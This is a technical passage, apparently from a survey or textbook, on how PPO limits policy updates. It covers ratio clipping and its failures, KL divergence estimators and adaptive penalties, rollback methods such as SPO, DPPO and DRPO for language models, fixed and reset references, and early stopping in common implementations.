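Wang and colleagues tested a million samples from their benchmark tasks and found that the condition held for 25% to 45% of them, depending on the task. A push in a random direction would satisfy it half the time. If the percentages refer to clipped samples, as the theorem suggests, then the rest of the batch pushes their ratios back towards the clipping range more often than it pushes them further out. That helps to explain why PPO does not fail constantly, but a large minority of clipped samples still move outwards with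 nothing to stop them. The condition may also hold more often when a network's internal features degrade, because the network then represents different states almost identically.

### How far the ratios go

In the same experiments, with ε = 0.2, the largest ratio in an update exceeded 4 on nearly every task. By the end of an update, more than 30% of the ratios were outside the clip range on Hopper, Walker2d and Reacher, a simulated arm.

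Sun and colleagues reported similar measurements in 2022 for Ant, the four-legged robot. They lowered the learning rate steadily from 0.0003 to zero, which should help keep updates small. With ε = 0.1, which earned the highest return, clipping nominally allows ratios from 0.9 to 1.1, but the measured ratios ranged from about 0.007 to 4.48. At the lowest ratio, an action had lost more than 99% of its probability in a single update. Clipping also failed to contain the ratios when the learning rate stayed constant, and extra epochs made them grow further even when it was lowered.

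Sun and colleagues prove a limit on *total variation*, the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. If every ratio lies between M₁ and M₂, the total variation in any state is at most the smaller of 1/M₁ − 1 and M₂ − 1. Ratios between 0.9 and 1.1 would limit it to 0.1. The measured range gives a limit of 3.48, which does not constrain the policy because total variation can never exceed 1. Sun and colleagues therefore propose ending the epochs early instead of clipping.

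The maximum ratio is a harsh test, however, because one sample among thousands determines it. Engstrom and colleagues measured both the maximum ratio and the average KL divergence on Humanoid, and found that PPO repeatedly exceeded its ratio limit while its average divergence stayed below 0.07, the limit in their TRPO runs. Action probabilities changed greatly for a few samples, but the policy as a whole changed moderately. A moderate average can still hide a large change in a state that matters, as in the earlier example of a robot about to trip.

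### Ratio and KL divergence measure different things

Even if clipping kept every sampled ratio inside the range, the KL divergence could be large. Suppose a state has only two actions and the sampled action has a positive advantage.

| Sampled action | Other action | Ratio | Clipped at ε = 0.2? | KL divergence | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 → 0.999 | 0.1 → 0.001 | 1.11 | no | 0.37 | 0.099 |
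| 0.001 → 0.002 | 0.999 → 0.998 | 2.00 | yes | 0.0003 | 0.001 |

The divergence in the first row is

KL = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.001) = −0.094 + 0.461 ≈ 0.37

Clipping blocks further change in the second row but allows it in the first, where the divergence is about 1,200 times larger. Nearly all of that divergence comes from the other action, whose probability has fallen by a factor of 100, giving it a ratio of 0.01. But PPO computes ratios only for the actions in the batch. A walking robot hardly ever returns to exactly the same posture, so the batch usually contains one action per state. Nine times in ten, that will be the action whose ratio is within the clipping range.

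Limiting the ratio also affects exploration, because it lets a common action gain far more probability than a rare one. An action with probability 0.001 can reach only 0.0012 before clipping removes its gradient. If the best action starts out rare, the policy may settle on a worse one before it has tried the best one often enough. Wang and colleagues found that policies stayed noticeably more random during training with versions of PPO that use KL divergence to decide when to clip.

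"Truly Proximal Policy Optimization" proves that a bounded ratio places no finite limit on the KL divergence in a state, either for three or more discrete actions or for the Gaussian distributions that robot policies normally use. With discrete actions, the sampled action can keep its probability while another action's probability drops to zero. A Gaussian can narrow and shift while keeping the same density at the sampled action. Suppose the previous policy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the sampled action is a torque of 1. A new policy with mean of about 0.763 and standard deviation 0.1 gives that torque the same density, so the ratio is 1, but the divergence is about 76.

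Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *Simple Policy Optimization* that this proof describes an extreme case with a single sample. Over a large batch, the average of |r − 1| estimates twice the total variation. In the first row above, the average is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.198, twice the total variation of 0.099. Keeping the ratios within ε of 1 for all actions would therefore keep the total variation below ε/2. This is a fair defence of the ratio as a measure of policy change, at least for total variation, but clipping still does not bound the change because the measured ratios do not stay within ε of 1.

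### The case that clipping is good enough

PPO still trains robots well, so an imperfect limit on policy changes may be enough. Alternatively, clipping may contribute little, and other parts of the code may explain PPO's performance. Engstrom and colleagues tested this second possibility in 2020. They identified nine additions in OpenAI's standard PPO code that the TRPO code lacked, such as scaling the rewards, normalising the observations, initialising the weights in a particular way and lowering the learning rate during training. They then trained PPO and TRPO with and without these additions, along with a version of PPO without clipping. Each average covers at least 80 trained policies.

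| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without them | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| PPO with additions but no clipping | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

The additions raised PPO's average by 557 on Walker2d and 371 on Hopper. With the additions, switching from TRPO to PPO raised the average by 242 on Walker2d and 47 on Hopper, but lowered it by 224 on Humanoid. Removing the clip made a clear difference only on Walker2d, where the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that high performance does not require clipping.

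The settings behind the last row complicate that conclusion. The learning rate for each version came from a search, and the rate for the policy without clipping was 5 to 7.5 times lower than PPO's. On Humanoid, it was 0.00002 instead of 0.00015. The version without clipping also used the best combination of additions found in the search, whereas ordinary PPO used the standard combination. So the experiment replaced clipping with another limit on policy change, namely smaller steps.

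Wang and colleagues got the opposite result. They used the same OpenAI code, with a learning rate of 0.0003, and either widened the clip range from 0.2 to 0.6 or removed clipping. Both versions failed on every task, and their returns fluctuated wildly. With ε = 0.6, the largest KL divergence in an update could reach 40. On this evidence, they call clipping indispensable.

The two findings are compatible if clipping mainly allows PPO to use a higher learning rate. Clipping removes most of the gradient that would move a ratio further out once it has crossed the boundary, and a suitable learning rate keeps the remaining drift tolerable. This would also fit the original 2017 comparison, where the objective without any limit did worse than a random policy at a learning rate that suited the clipped version. Under this explanation, clipping is good enough when someone has tuned the learning rate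 and the number of epochs to go with it. Neither paper tested whether a well-tuned combination still works after the environment changes.

### Pulling the policy back

The obvious repair is to give a sample a reversed gradient once it has gone too far. Wang and colleagues call this *rollback*. Their simplest version replaces the flat part of the clipped objective with a downward slope. For a positive advantage and a ratio above 1 + ε, the term becomes

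[ −α × r + (1 + α)(1 + ε) ] × Â

where α sets the strength of the pull. With α = 0.3, ε = 0.2 and an advantage of 1, a ratio of 1.5 contributes 1.11 instead of the 1.2 that ordinary clipping would give. Reducing the ratio now improves the objective.

Their full method, Truly PPO, also replaces the ratio with KL divergence as the trigger:

L = r × Â − α × KL(old, new), if the state's KL is at least δ and r × Â ≥ Â

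L = r × Â − α × δ, otherwise

The constant in the second line has no gradient and only keeps the objective from jumping at the boundary. Truly PPO thus applies a KL penalty state by state, and only to samples whose probability has moved in the direction their advantage favours. With δ = 0.03, the value used for most of the tasks, the penalty would apply in the first row of the two-action table but not the second.

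Wang and colleagues prove that an idealised version never makes the policy worse. That version uses the maximum divergence over all states and sets α to the constant from the TRPO bound. The constant came to 39,600 in the earlier example, but the experiments used α = 5, so the guarantee does not cover them. Each experiment used ten seeds, with a million time steps per seed, or 20 million on Humanoid, and the reported return is the average over the last 40% of episodes.

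| Task | PPO | Rollback on the ratio | KL trigger, no rollback | Truly PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6621 | 7344 | 6511 | 6857 |
| HalfCheetah | 4600 | 4618 | 5047 | 5159 |
| Walker2d | 3276 | 3850 | 3635 | 4085 |
| Hopper | 2849 | 3014 | 2963 | 3264 |
| Swimmer | 100 | 116 | 99 | 94 |
| Reacher | −6.7 | −7.8 | −6.4 | −6.4 |

Truly PPO outperformed PPO on five of the six tasks. The largest gain was 25%, on Walker2d, where it also reached a return of 3,000 in 244,000 time steps, compared with PPO's 454,000. But rollback based on the ratio alone did better than Truly PPO on Humanoid and Swimmer, so the results support rollback more clearly than they support using KL divergence to trigger it. Smaller divergences also did not always lead to higher returns. On some tasks, Truly PPO had slightly larger divergences than the version with a KL trigger and no rollback, yet it usually achieved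 higher returns.

Xie and colleagues remove the boundary altogether. Simple Policy Optimization (SPO) subtracts a quadratic penalty from each sample's term:

r × Â − ( |Â| / 2ε ) × (r − 1)²

Each term peaks where PPO's gradient would become zero, at r = 1 + ε for a positive advantage and r = 1 − ε for a negative one. The penalty contains |Â| so that the peak's location does not depend on the size of the advantage. The next table gives the slope of each objective with respect to the ratio, for an advantage of 1 and ε = 0.2.

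| Ratio | Slope with clipping | Slope with SPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

SPO's push on the ratio weakens as the ratio approaches 1.2, then reverses and grows stronger the further the ratio moves past it. This doesn't guarantee that every ratio stays in range, because the samples share weights and there may be no setting of them that puts every ratio at its peak. It worked well in practice, however, when Xie and colleagues trained PPO and SPO on six MuJoCo tasks with five seeds each, changing only the objective. They recorded the largest batch average of |r − 1| during training. With seven-layer policy networks, this value ranged from 113 to 4,019 for PPO and never exceeded 0.2 for SPO. SPO's returns were also 1.5 to 7.8 times as high as PPO's across the six tasks.

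With three layers, the results were much closer, with PPO earning more on three tasks and SPO on the other three. On four of the tasks, PPO's largest average ratio deviation was between 0.16 and 0.23, and PPO earned more than SPO on three of those four. On the other two, the deviation exceeded 2,500 and SPO earned more. Plain clipping was therefore competitive where the ratios stayed close to 1. Xie and colleagues kept the other settings fixed when they deepened the networks, so a lower learning rate might have kept some of PPO's runs from failing. Their experiment shows that PPO's settings can stop working when the network changes, and that SPO tolerated this change much better.

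*Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) later applied the same penalty to a planner that chooses controls by sampling many candidate sequences. The penalty can only lower the objective, so the planner's guarantee against getting worse still holds for any update that keeps the penalised objective at or above its starting value.

### Rare tokens in language models

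A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its actions are the *tokens*, or pieces of words, that may come next. Developers now train many language models with GRPO, a variant of PPO that keeps the clipped objective but replaces the critic with a comparison among several answers to the same prompt. Because the vocabulary is very large and most tokens are unlikely, the ratio is a much worse guide to divergence in these models. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001. Its ratio is 100, although less than a thousandth of the total probability has moved. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 moves far more probability, 0.19, but its ratio of 0.81 is just inside the usual clipping range.

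Numerical error may also cause clipping to discard rare tokens before the policy has changed. Training systems usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Because of rounding and small differences in implementation, the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token even when the weights are identical. The ratios should be exactly 1 at the first gradient step, but these differences shift them. An error of 0.0001 in the probability changes the ratio by only 0.0002 for a token with probability 0.5, but doubles it for a token with probability 0.0001.

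Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), a method by Qi and colleagues, replaces the ratio test with a test based on divergence. It removes a sample's gradient only if the probability has moved in the direction that the advantage favours and the divergence in that state exceeds a threshold δ. Computing the full divergence over a large vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version treats the sampled token as one outcome and all other tokens as another. The total variation is then the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. A more detailed version, which tracks the 20 most likely tokens, performed about the same. The choice of divergence still matters. At a threshold of 0.15, the version with total variation would keep the gradients for both rows of the two-action table, because the larger change in probability is only 0.099.

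A test of stability used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach a perfect score. Two methods without a trust region collapsed as the mismatch between the training program and the text generator grew, despite very low learning rates. DPPO came close to a perfect score, but it also collapsed when it measured the policy change from probabilities that the training program had recomputed instead of those that the text generator had used.

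They also looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent collapse, and found it was enough to block samples with a negative advantage whose token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These made up no more than 0.5% of the samples. Raising the threshold to 0.8 did not prevent collapse. These results are good evidence that a few extreme changes cause the collapse, but they aren't evidence against the ratio test. A token whose probability has fallen by at least 0.5 must have a ratio of 0.5 or less, so ordinary clipping at a ratio of 0.8 would also remove these samples if it used the generator's probabilities.

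The stronger evidence against ratio clipping is that it can slow learning. When Qi and colleagues switched off clipping for tokens with a probability below 0.1, a GRPO run learned substantially faster. Removing only the upper limit for those tokens brought little benefit, and removing only the lower limit gave fast early learning followed by a decline. In five larger experiments on mathematics problems, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached higher scores, while the baselines often became unstable. Qi and colleagues accept that the ratio may be an adequate measure in traditional tasks with few possible actions, so these results do not show that PPO works poorly for robots.

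Like PPO, DPPO removes a gradient without reversing it, so it does not pull back a probability that has moved too far. An SPO-style penalty would, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) applies SPO's argument to language models. But SPO measures change by the probability ratio. For the token that rose from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100, so an SPO penalty with ε = 0.2 would multiply the ordinary gradient by 1 − 99/0.2 = −494. A single rare token could then dominate the step. Rare tokens are not negligible, since Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* that tokens with a probability of 0.01 or less made up 7.8% of those that one large model sampled.

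Their method, Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO), multiplies SPO's penalty by the token's previous probability and uses δ in place of ε. When the probability has moved in the direction that the advantage favours, the multiplier on the gradient becomes

1 − |new probability − previous probability| / δ

With δ = 0.15, the rare token's multiplier is 0.993, so its update is almost unchanged. A token that moves by 0.3 gets a multiplier of −1, which pushes it back at full strength. Yao and colleagues compared DRPO with GRPO, SPO, DPPO and an objective with no limit in six settings, with models of 1.5 to 35 billion parameters and some runs at reduced numerical precision. DRPO matched or beat the best of the others in all six. GRPO and SPO were generally unstable, and often collapsed at low precision. SPO's advantage on deep robot networks did not carry over to these models.

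It is less certain that DRPO gains from pulling the policy back. A version that applied the penalty only outside DPPO's boundary did about as well as the full method, which supports the idea. However, Yao and colleagues give the threshold in their main runs as 12.5. If that is the δ in the formula, then because no probability can change by more than 1, the multiplier could never fall below 0.92 and no gradient would reverse. The number may instead be a penalty strength, in which case their explanation could still hold. There is clearer evidence that some limit is needed. The objective without one did well in some settings but lost accuracy during training in three of the six, and on a 4-billion-parameter model accuracy fell from 0.25 to 0.17.

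## Measuring and penalising KL divergence

The probability ratio of one sampled action is a poor measure of how much the whole policy has changed, so many PPO programs also track the KL divergence between the previous and current policies. Some only log it, while others use it to penalise or limit the update. All of them have to calculate it from a batch.

### Exact KL from the distributions

If a program keeps the previous policy's full output for every state in the batch, it can compute the divergence in each of those states exactly. With a few discrete actions, it adds up one term per action, as in the three-action walker example. Robot policies normally use a Gaussian for each joint's torque, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of two Gaussian densities, whose formula Santana (2025) gives in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*,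 and averaging over torques from the previous policy yields

KL(old, new) = ln(σ_new/σ_old) + [ σ_old² + (μ_old − μ_new)² ] / (2σ_new²) − 1/2

When the two widths are equal, this reduces to (μ_old − μ_new)²/(2σ²). Moving the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation gives a KL of 0.005, and moving it by a full standard deviation gives 0.5. With the mean fixed, halving σ gives 0.81 and doubling it gives 0.32, so narrowing the distribution raises the KL more than widening it by the same factor.

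If the policy samples each motor's torque independently, the total KL divergence is the sum of the divergences for each motor. Shifting every mean torque by a tenth of a standard deviation gives a KL of 0.03 for a walker with six motors and 0.105 for a humanoid with 21, so a given target KL allows a smaller change per motor on a robot with more motors.

In TRPO, Schulman and colleagues calculated the KL divergence exactly over actions, then averaged it over a sample of states that the previous policy had visited.

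### Three estimates from sampled log-ratios

Many programs store only the probability of the action that the policy actually took. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three ways of estimating the divergence from such data. With r as the usual ratio of current to previous probability, they are

k1 = −log r

k2 = (log r)² / 2

k3 = (r − 1) − log r

The first estimate, k1, follows from the definition of KL divergence. KL(old, new) is the average of log(old/new) over the previous policy's actions, and log(old/new) is −log r. This makes k1 unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. It is also noisy, because it is negative for every action that has become more likely, although the divergence itself can't be negative.

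The other two use the fact that r averages exactly 1 over the previous policy's actions. (Multiplying new/old by the old probability leaves the new probability, and the new probabilities sum to 1.) Write x for log r, so that r = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 and so on. Since r averages 1, the terms after the 1 must average zero, and therefore

KL = average of −x = average of ( x²/2 + x³/6 + … )

The estimate k2 keeps only the first term of this series and is accurate when the policies are close. The estimate k3 equals the whole series for each sample. It adds r − 1 to k1, and since r − 1 averages zero, k3 is unbiased, like k1. It is never negative because log r never exceeds r − 1.

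The three-action walker's probabilities for push, hold and ease off went from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. The true KL divergence between the old and new distributions is 0.0211.

| Sample | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.200 | −0.182 | 0.0166 | 0.0177 |
| Hold | 0.833 | 0.182 | 0.0166 | 0.0157 |
| Ease off | 0.750 | 0.288 | 0.0414 | 0.0377 |
| Average of 3 pushes, 1 hold, 1 ease off | | −0.015 | 0.0216 | 0.0213 |
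| Average of 2 pushes, 2 holds, 1 ease off | | 0.058 | 0.0216 | 0.0209 |

Replacing one push with one hold moves k1 from a negative value to nearly three times the true one. The other two hardly change.

Schulman measured bias and spread (the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate) using ten million samples from Gaussians of equal width. The table gives both as multiples of the true divergence.

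| Estimate | Bias at KL 0.005 | Spread at KL 0.005 | Bias at KL 0.5 | Spread at KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

The relative noise in k1 grows as the policies get closer. If the mean shifts by m standard deviations, k1 has a standard deviation of m but the divergence is only m²/2. At a KL of 0.005, a minibatch of 64 independent samples gives k1 a standard error of 0.0125, so the estimate is negative about a third of the time. The standard error of k3 is about 0.0009. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* reports the same problem with k1 in language models and proposes a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which replaces part of the sampling with an exact average.

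Schulman concludes that k3 looks strictly better than k2, which is true for the small divergences that PPO aims for but not for large ones. If the mean shifts by two standard deviations, the divergence is 2, and the same Gaussian algebra gives k3 a spread of 3.5 times the true value, against 2.4 for k2 and 1 for k1. The spread of k3 is so large because k3 contains the ratio r itself, which can become enormous for a few samples. A high k3 reading is still a good reason for alarm, but its exact size is not a reliable estimate of the divergence.

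With samples from the previous policy, k1 and k3 measure KL(old, new), the direction that TRPO limits, and k2 approximates it. For KL(new, old), Schulman gives r log r − (r − 1), also using samples from the previous policy. A comment in the Stable-Baselines3 code calls its k3 estimate "reverse" KL, but people use that name for both directions, so it is safer to check which policy supplied the samples. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 estimates neither direction if the samples don't come from the distribution its formula assumes. This can happen in language-model training when the text generator and the training program assign different probabilities to the same token.

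Training can also introduce error. The claim that k1 and k3 are unbiased assumes that the current policy is independent of the sampled actions, but PPO has spent several epochs fitting the policy to those actions. The average of r − 1 over the batch may therefore be some way from zero. This average is the difference between the k3 and k1 estimates, so comparing them is a way to check for this error with little extra computation.

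Stable-Baselines3 computes the k3 estimate of KL divergence on each minibatch before the gradient step and logs the average over the last epoch it ran. The logged value therefore leaves out the effect of the final gradient step. Early epochs, when the policy has changed little, lower the logged clip fraction because it is averaged over all epochs, but they are not included in the KL average.

### What the average hides

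All these figures are averages over states, so they can be low even when the policy has changed a lot in a few critical states, such as the one just before the walker trips.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* contains the best-known guarantee for an average. If the average divergence is at most δ, and the update does not lower the surrogate objective, then

J(new) − J(old) ≥ −√(2δ) × γ × A_worst / (1 − γ)²

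A_worst is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any single state. The guarantee therefore still depends on the worst state, even though the divergence is an average. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and A_worst = 1, it limits the fall in return only to 1,400. The exact identity for returns already limits the fall to 100, and the guarantee gives a tighter limit only when δ is below about 0.00005. TRPO succeeds in experiments with δ = 0.01, but this theory does not explain why.

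A program that computes exact divergences can log the largest one in the batch as well as the average, with almost no extra computation. Sampled estimates are much less useful for finding the largest divergence, because there is usually only one action per state. In the earlier example, where the probability of a common action went from 0.9 to 0.999, the true divergence was 0.37. A single sample gives a k3 of 0.006 nine times in ten and 3.6 one time in ten, so only an average over many similar states would be close to 0.37.

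Statistics from the batch cover only states that the robot visited. The policy uses the same weights in every state, so an update based on steady walking also changes what the robot would do after a fall. If the batch contains no falls, that change could be large without affecting the measured KL.

### The adaptive penalty

The obvious use for the measurement is to subtract it from the objective. Schulman and colleagues proposed this in 2017 as an alternative or an addition to clipping:

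L_KLPEN = batch average of [ r × Â − β × KL(old, new) ]

At the first gradient step the two policies are identical and the divergence is at its minimum, so the penalty has no gradient and, like clipping, cannot shorten that step. Afterwards it pulls the policy back more strongly the further the policy moves. For this reason, *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the penalised objective as implicitly defining a trust region, which the clipped objective does not. The size of that region is unknown in advance because it depends on β, the scale of the advantages and the shape of the objective, all of which can change during training. Schulman and colleagues found that a fixed β was not enough.

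Their solution is to choose a target KL and let the program adjust β.

1. Run all the epochs with the current β.
2. Measure the average divergence d between the previous and the updated policy.
3. If d is more than 1.5 times the target, double β. If d is less than the target divided by 1.5, halve it. Otherwise leave it alone.
4. Use the new β for the next update.

With a target of 0.01, β stays the same when d is between about 0.0067 and 0.015. Schulman and colleagues chose 1.5 and 2 by rule of thumb and report that the algorithm is not very sensitive to them or to the initial β.

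The correction to β always comes one update late. For small changes, the surrogate gain is proportional to the distance the policy moves, and the divergence is proportional to the square of that distance. If each update runs until the penalised objective peaks, the resulting divergence is therefore proportional to (advantage size / β)². If the advantages then double for two updates, perhaps because a designer has rescaled the reward in a program that does not normalise advantages, the first of those updates produces four times the divergence, because β has not yet changed.

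| Update | Advantages | β used | KL at the end | β for the next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 2 | doubled | 1 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 3 | doubled | 2 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 4 | normal | 2 | 0.0025 | 1 |
| 5 | normal | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

In update 2, the divergence reaches 0.04, four times the target. Doubling β brings the next update back to 0.01, but it does not undo update 2, and the robot collects its next data with a policy that has changed too much. When the advantages return to normal, the program makes one update that is too small. If the epochs end well before the peak, β has less effect, and bringing the divergence down from 0.04 to 0.01 may take two or more doublings.

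The rule for adjusting β works when consecutive updates resemble each other. If a single unlucky batch caused the jump in KL divergence, the larger β penalises the next, ordinary update more than necessary. Schulman and colleagues report that the KL divergence is rarely far from the target, but their tests used fixed physics and rewards.

*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017) used the adaptive penalty on a much larger scale, spreading the work over many machines. Simulated bodies learned to run, jump and crouch their way through obstacle courses, and a two-legged walker cleared hurdles nearly as tall as itself. On three simpler benchmarks, the method performed about as well as TRPO. Each episode had a new course, but the program drew every course from the same fixed statistics, so this variety was not an environment shift. Heess and colleagues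 also adopted modifications from Schulman's public code, including an extra loss term that penalises large violations of the limit. This term acts during the update, which reduces the problem of late correction. Its use also suggests that the simple rule was not quite sufficient in practice. In the 2017 comparison, the adaptive penalty scored slightly below clipping.

### Small updates add up

A limit on each update controls how fast the policy moves, and places no limit on how far it goes in the end. For a Gaussian of constant width, a KL of 0.01 corresponds to a shift of √0.02, or 0.141 standard deviations. A hundred such updates in the same direction move the mean by 14.1 standard deviations, and the divergence from the starting policy is then

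14.14² / 2 = 100

If a hundred updates each have a KL divergence of 0.01 and all move the policy in the same direction, the divergence between the first and last policies is 100. This is 10,000 times the divergence of one update, because KL grows with the square of the distance. The two policies almost never choose similar torques. If the updates went in random directions instead, the expected divergence would be only 1.

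Large drift from the initial policy is usually desirable. A robot that starts with random movements has to end up far from them, so there is no reason to penalise that distance. Limiting drift can be useful when the initial policy is already good. Developers who apply reinforcement learning to a pretrained language model often penalise divergence from the original model, which stays frozen as a *fixed reference*. This penalty limits total drift and helps to preserve the model's existing behaviour and the diversity of its answers, including qualities that the reward does not measure.

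Penalising divergence from a fixed reference also limits how much the policy can improve. With a penalty of β × KL(current, reference), the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the original model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then β = 0.5 raises the odds of a correct answer by a factor of e² = 7.4. This brings the probability to 45%, and further training cannot raise it. With β = 0.1 it could reach 99.96%, but a penalty that weak also lets the policy move far from the reference before restraining it much. After an environment shift, a fixed reference would also keep pulling a robot's policy towards a gait that suited the old floor.

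The penalty is also easy to get wrong in code. For the penalty on KL(old, new), the samples come from a policy that no longer changes, and differentiating k1 gives the correct gradient on average. With a fixed reference, the samples usually come from the policy in training, and the choice of actions then depends on the weights too. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show what happens if a program differentiates each estimate as though this dependence did not exist:

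| Estimate that the program differentiates | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| Plain log-ratio, like k1 | zero |
| Half the squared log-ratio, like k2 | correct |
| Low-noise version, like k3 | that of KL(reference, current), the opposite direction |

Thus, of the three estimates, only the biased one has the right gradient. In a small test problem, the plain version added only noise, and the divergence rose when it should have fallen. The k3 version pulled the policy towards the reference, but when Tang and Munos added a reward, it led to a different final policy from the intended one. They found such errors in open-source libraries and in the published pseudocode of GRPO. Reusing a batch for several steps adds another mismatch, since the samples then come from a slightly older policy. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that, in this case, none of the set-ups it studies gives an unbiased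 gradient for the divergence over whole answers.

### Resetting the reference

Periodically replacing the reference with the latest policy is one way to get around the limit on improvement. In the example with β = 0.5, each reset allows the odds of a correct answer to grow by another factor of 7.4. The probability of a correct answer can then rise from 10% to 45%, 86% and 98% over three rounds, while the penalty stays strong.

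*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, from November 2026, gives a less obvious reason for resets. It measures a model by its *coverage*, the expected number of attempts before it produces a best possible answer, averaged over prompts, so lower is better. In one constructed problem with a single prompt, the original model's coverage is at most six. REINFORCE then raises the average reward at every step while the best answer becomes exponentially rare, because probability moves to answers that are better than average but not the best. When the best answer has almost vanished, the gradient that could make it likely again has almost vanished too, and reward stays on a long plateau. This *coverage collapse* happens even with exact gradients, so it isn't caused by noise.

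A fixed reference does not prevent it. To get within ε of the best reward, β must be of the order of ε or smaller, and a penalty that weak pushes back strongly only after the best answer has become exponentially rare. With frequent resets, β can stay large, since each round needs to make only a modest improvement. If every round comes close enough to its own optimum, then after T rounds the remaining shortfall in reward is at most

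β × ln(2C) / T

where C is the original model's coverage. For most prompts, every policy along the way also produces a best answer at least half as often as the original model did. With β = 1, C = 6 and T = 100, the shortfall is at most 0.025 and the promise about best answers covers at least 79% of prompts. "Close enough" is a severe condition, however. Each round must end within a KL of about 0.00000005 of its optimum, whereas many training programs take only one to four gradient steps per round.

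The theory's versions of PPO reset the reference with each batch, so they penalise distance from the previous policy, as the adaptive scheme of 2017 does, although they measure KL in the opposite direction. The result therefore supports penalising each update strongly while letting the policy drift over many updates. In this account, clipping is secondary and keeps large probability ratios from increasing the number of samples needed. The clip range for the theory's penalty is 0.14 to 7.4, far wider than the usual 0.8 to 1.2, and a stronger penalty would call for a narrower range.

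The collapse is proved for one constructed problem and for REINFORCE, so the proof doesn't establish how often it happens in practice. The full guarantees assume a simple model with frozen features and treat each answer as a single action. ProRL, a method for long training runs on language models, provides some practical support. Its developers reported that the penalty towards a fixed reference could come to dominate the loss and slow learning, so they reset the reference periodically. But the theory accounts only for reward. If the reward omits something the original model did well, a fixed reference partly protects that behaviour, and each reset weakens that protection.

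## Ending the epochs early

An *early stop* limits how far the policy moves during an update, whereas the adaptive KL penalty adjusts only at the next update, after the policy has already moved too far. The program repeatedly measures how far the policy has moved, and once that distance passes a threshold, it skips the remaining gradient steps and collects a new batch. It usually still uses the clipped objective.

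### Where the check sits

PPO implementations differ in what they measure, how often they measure it and what happens to the critic. The table compares OpenAI's *Source code for spinup.algos.pytorch.ppo.ppo*, part of the teaching library Spinning Up, with the code in Stable-Baselines3 and a listing in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The step counts in the last two columns assume a batch of 2,048 time steps.

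| | OpenAI's Spinning Up | Stable-Baselines3 | *Deep Reinforcement Learning* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default target KL | 0.01 | none, so no stop | 0.02 |
| Stops when KL exceeds | 0.015 | 1.5 × target | 0.03 |
| Time of the check | before each gradient step | before each gradient step | after each epoch |
| Data for the estimate | whole batch of 4,000 | next minibatch of 64 | last minibatch of 256 |
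| Most policy steps per update | 80 | 320 | 80 |
| Critic after a stop | takes all of its 80 steps | stops too | stops too |

All three stop at 1.5 times the target, so a target of 0.01 gives a threshold of 0.015. Stable-Baselines3 leaves early stopping off by default, although according to a comment in its code, clipping "is not enough to prevent large update".

Spinning Up trains the policy first and then the critic, in separate loops. The other two programs add the policy and critic losses together and take one step on the sum, so ending the loop stops training for both. If the loop ends early, the critic learns little from the batch, and its errors carry over into the next set of advantages. However, if the two networks share weights, training the critic further would also change the policy.

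### The step that crosses the threshold

A stop prevents the next gradient step, but the step that crossed the threshold has already changed the policy. The size of the overshoot depends on the size of the steps. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so n equal steps in the same direction produce about n² times the divergence of one. With a threshold of 0.015 and a check before every step, this gives:

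| KL after one step | Steps taken | KL when the update stops | KL if the last step is undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 13 | 0.0169 | 0.0144 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |

The last column shows a *rollback*, in which the program saves the weights before each step and restores them if the step crosses the threshold. This differs from the rollback of Wang and colleagues, which reverses a gradient. Restoring the weights keeps the measured divergence within the limit but discards the last step's update.

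Neither version works when the learning rate is too high, as in the bottom row. Like clipping, a stop cannot prevent or shorten the first step. With a plain stop, every update is then a single step that overshoots the threshold by a factor of more than three. With a rollback, the policy does not change, and probably won't on the next batch either. Spinning Up logs the step at which each update ended, and a value that is regularly 1 or 2 is a sign that the learning rate is too high.

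### Noisy readings and unused data

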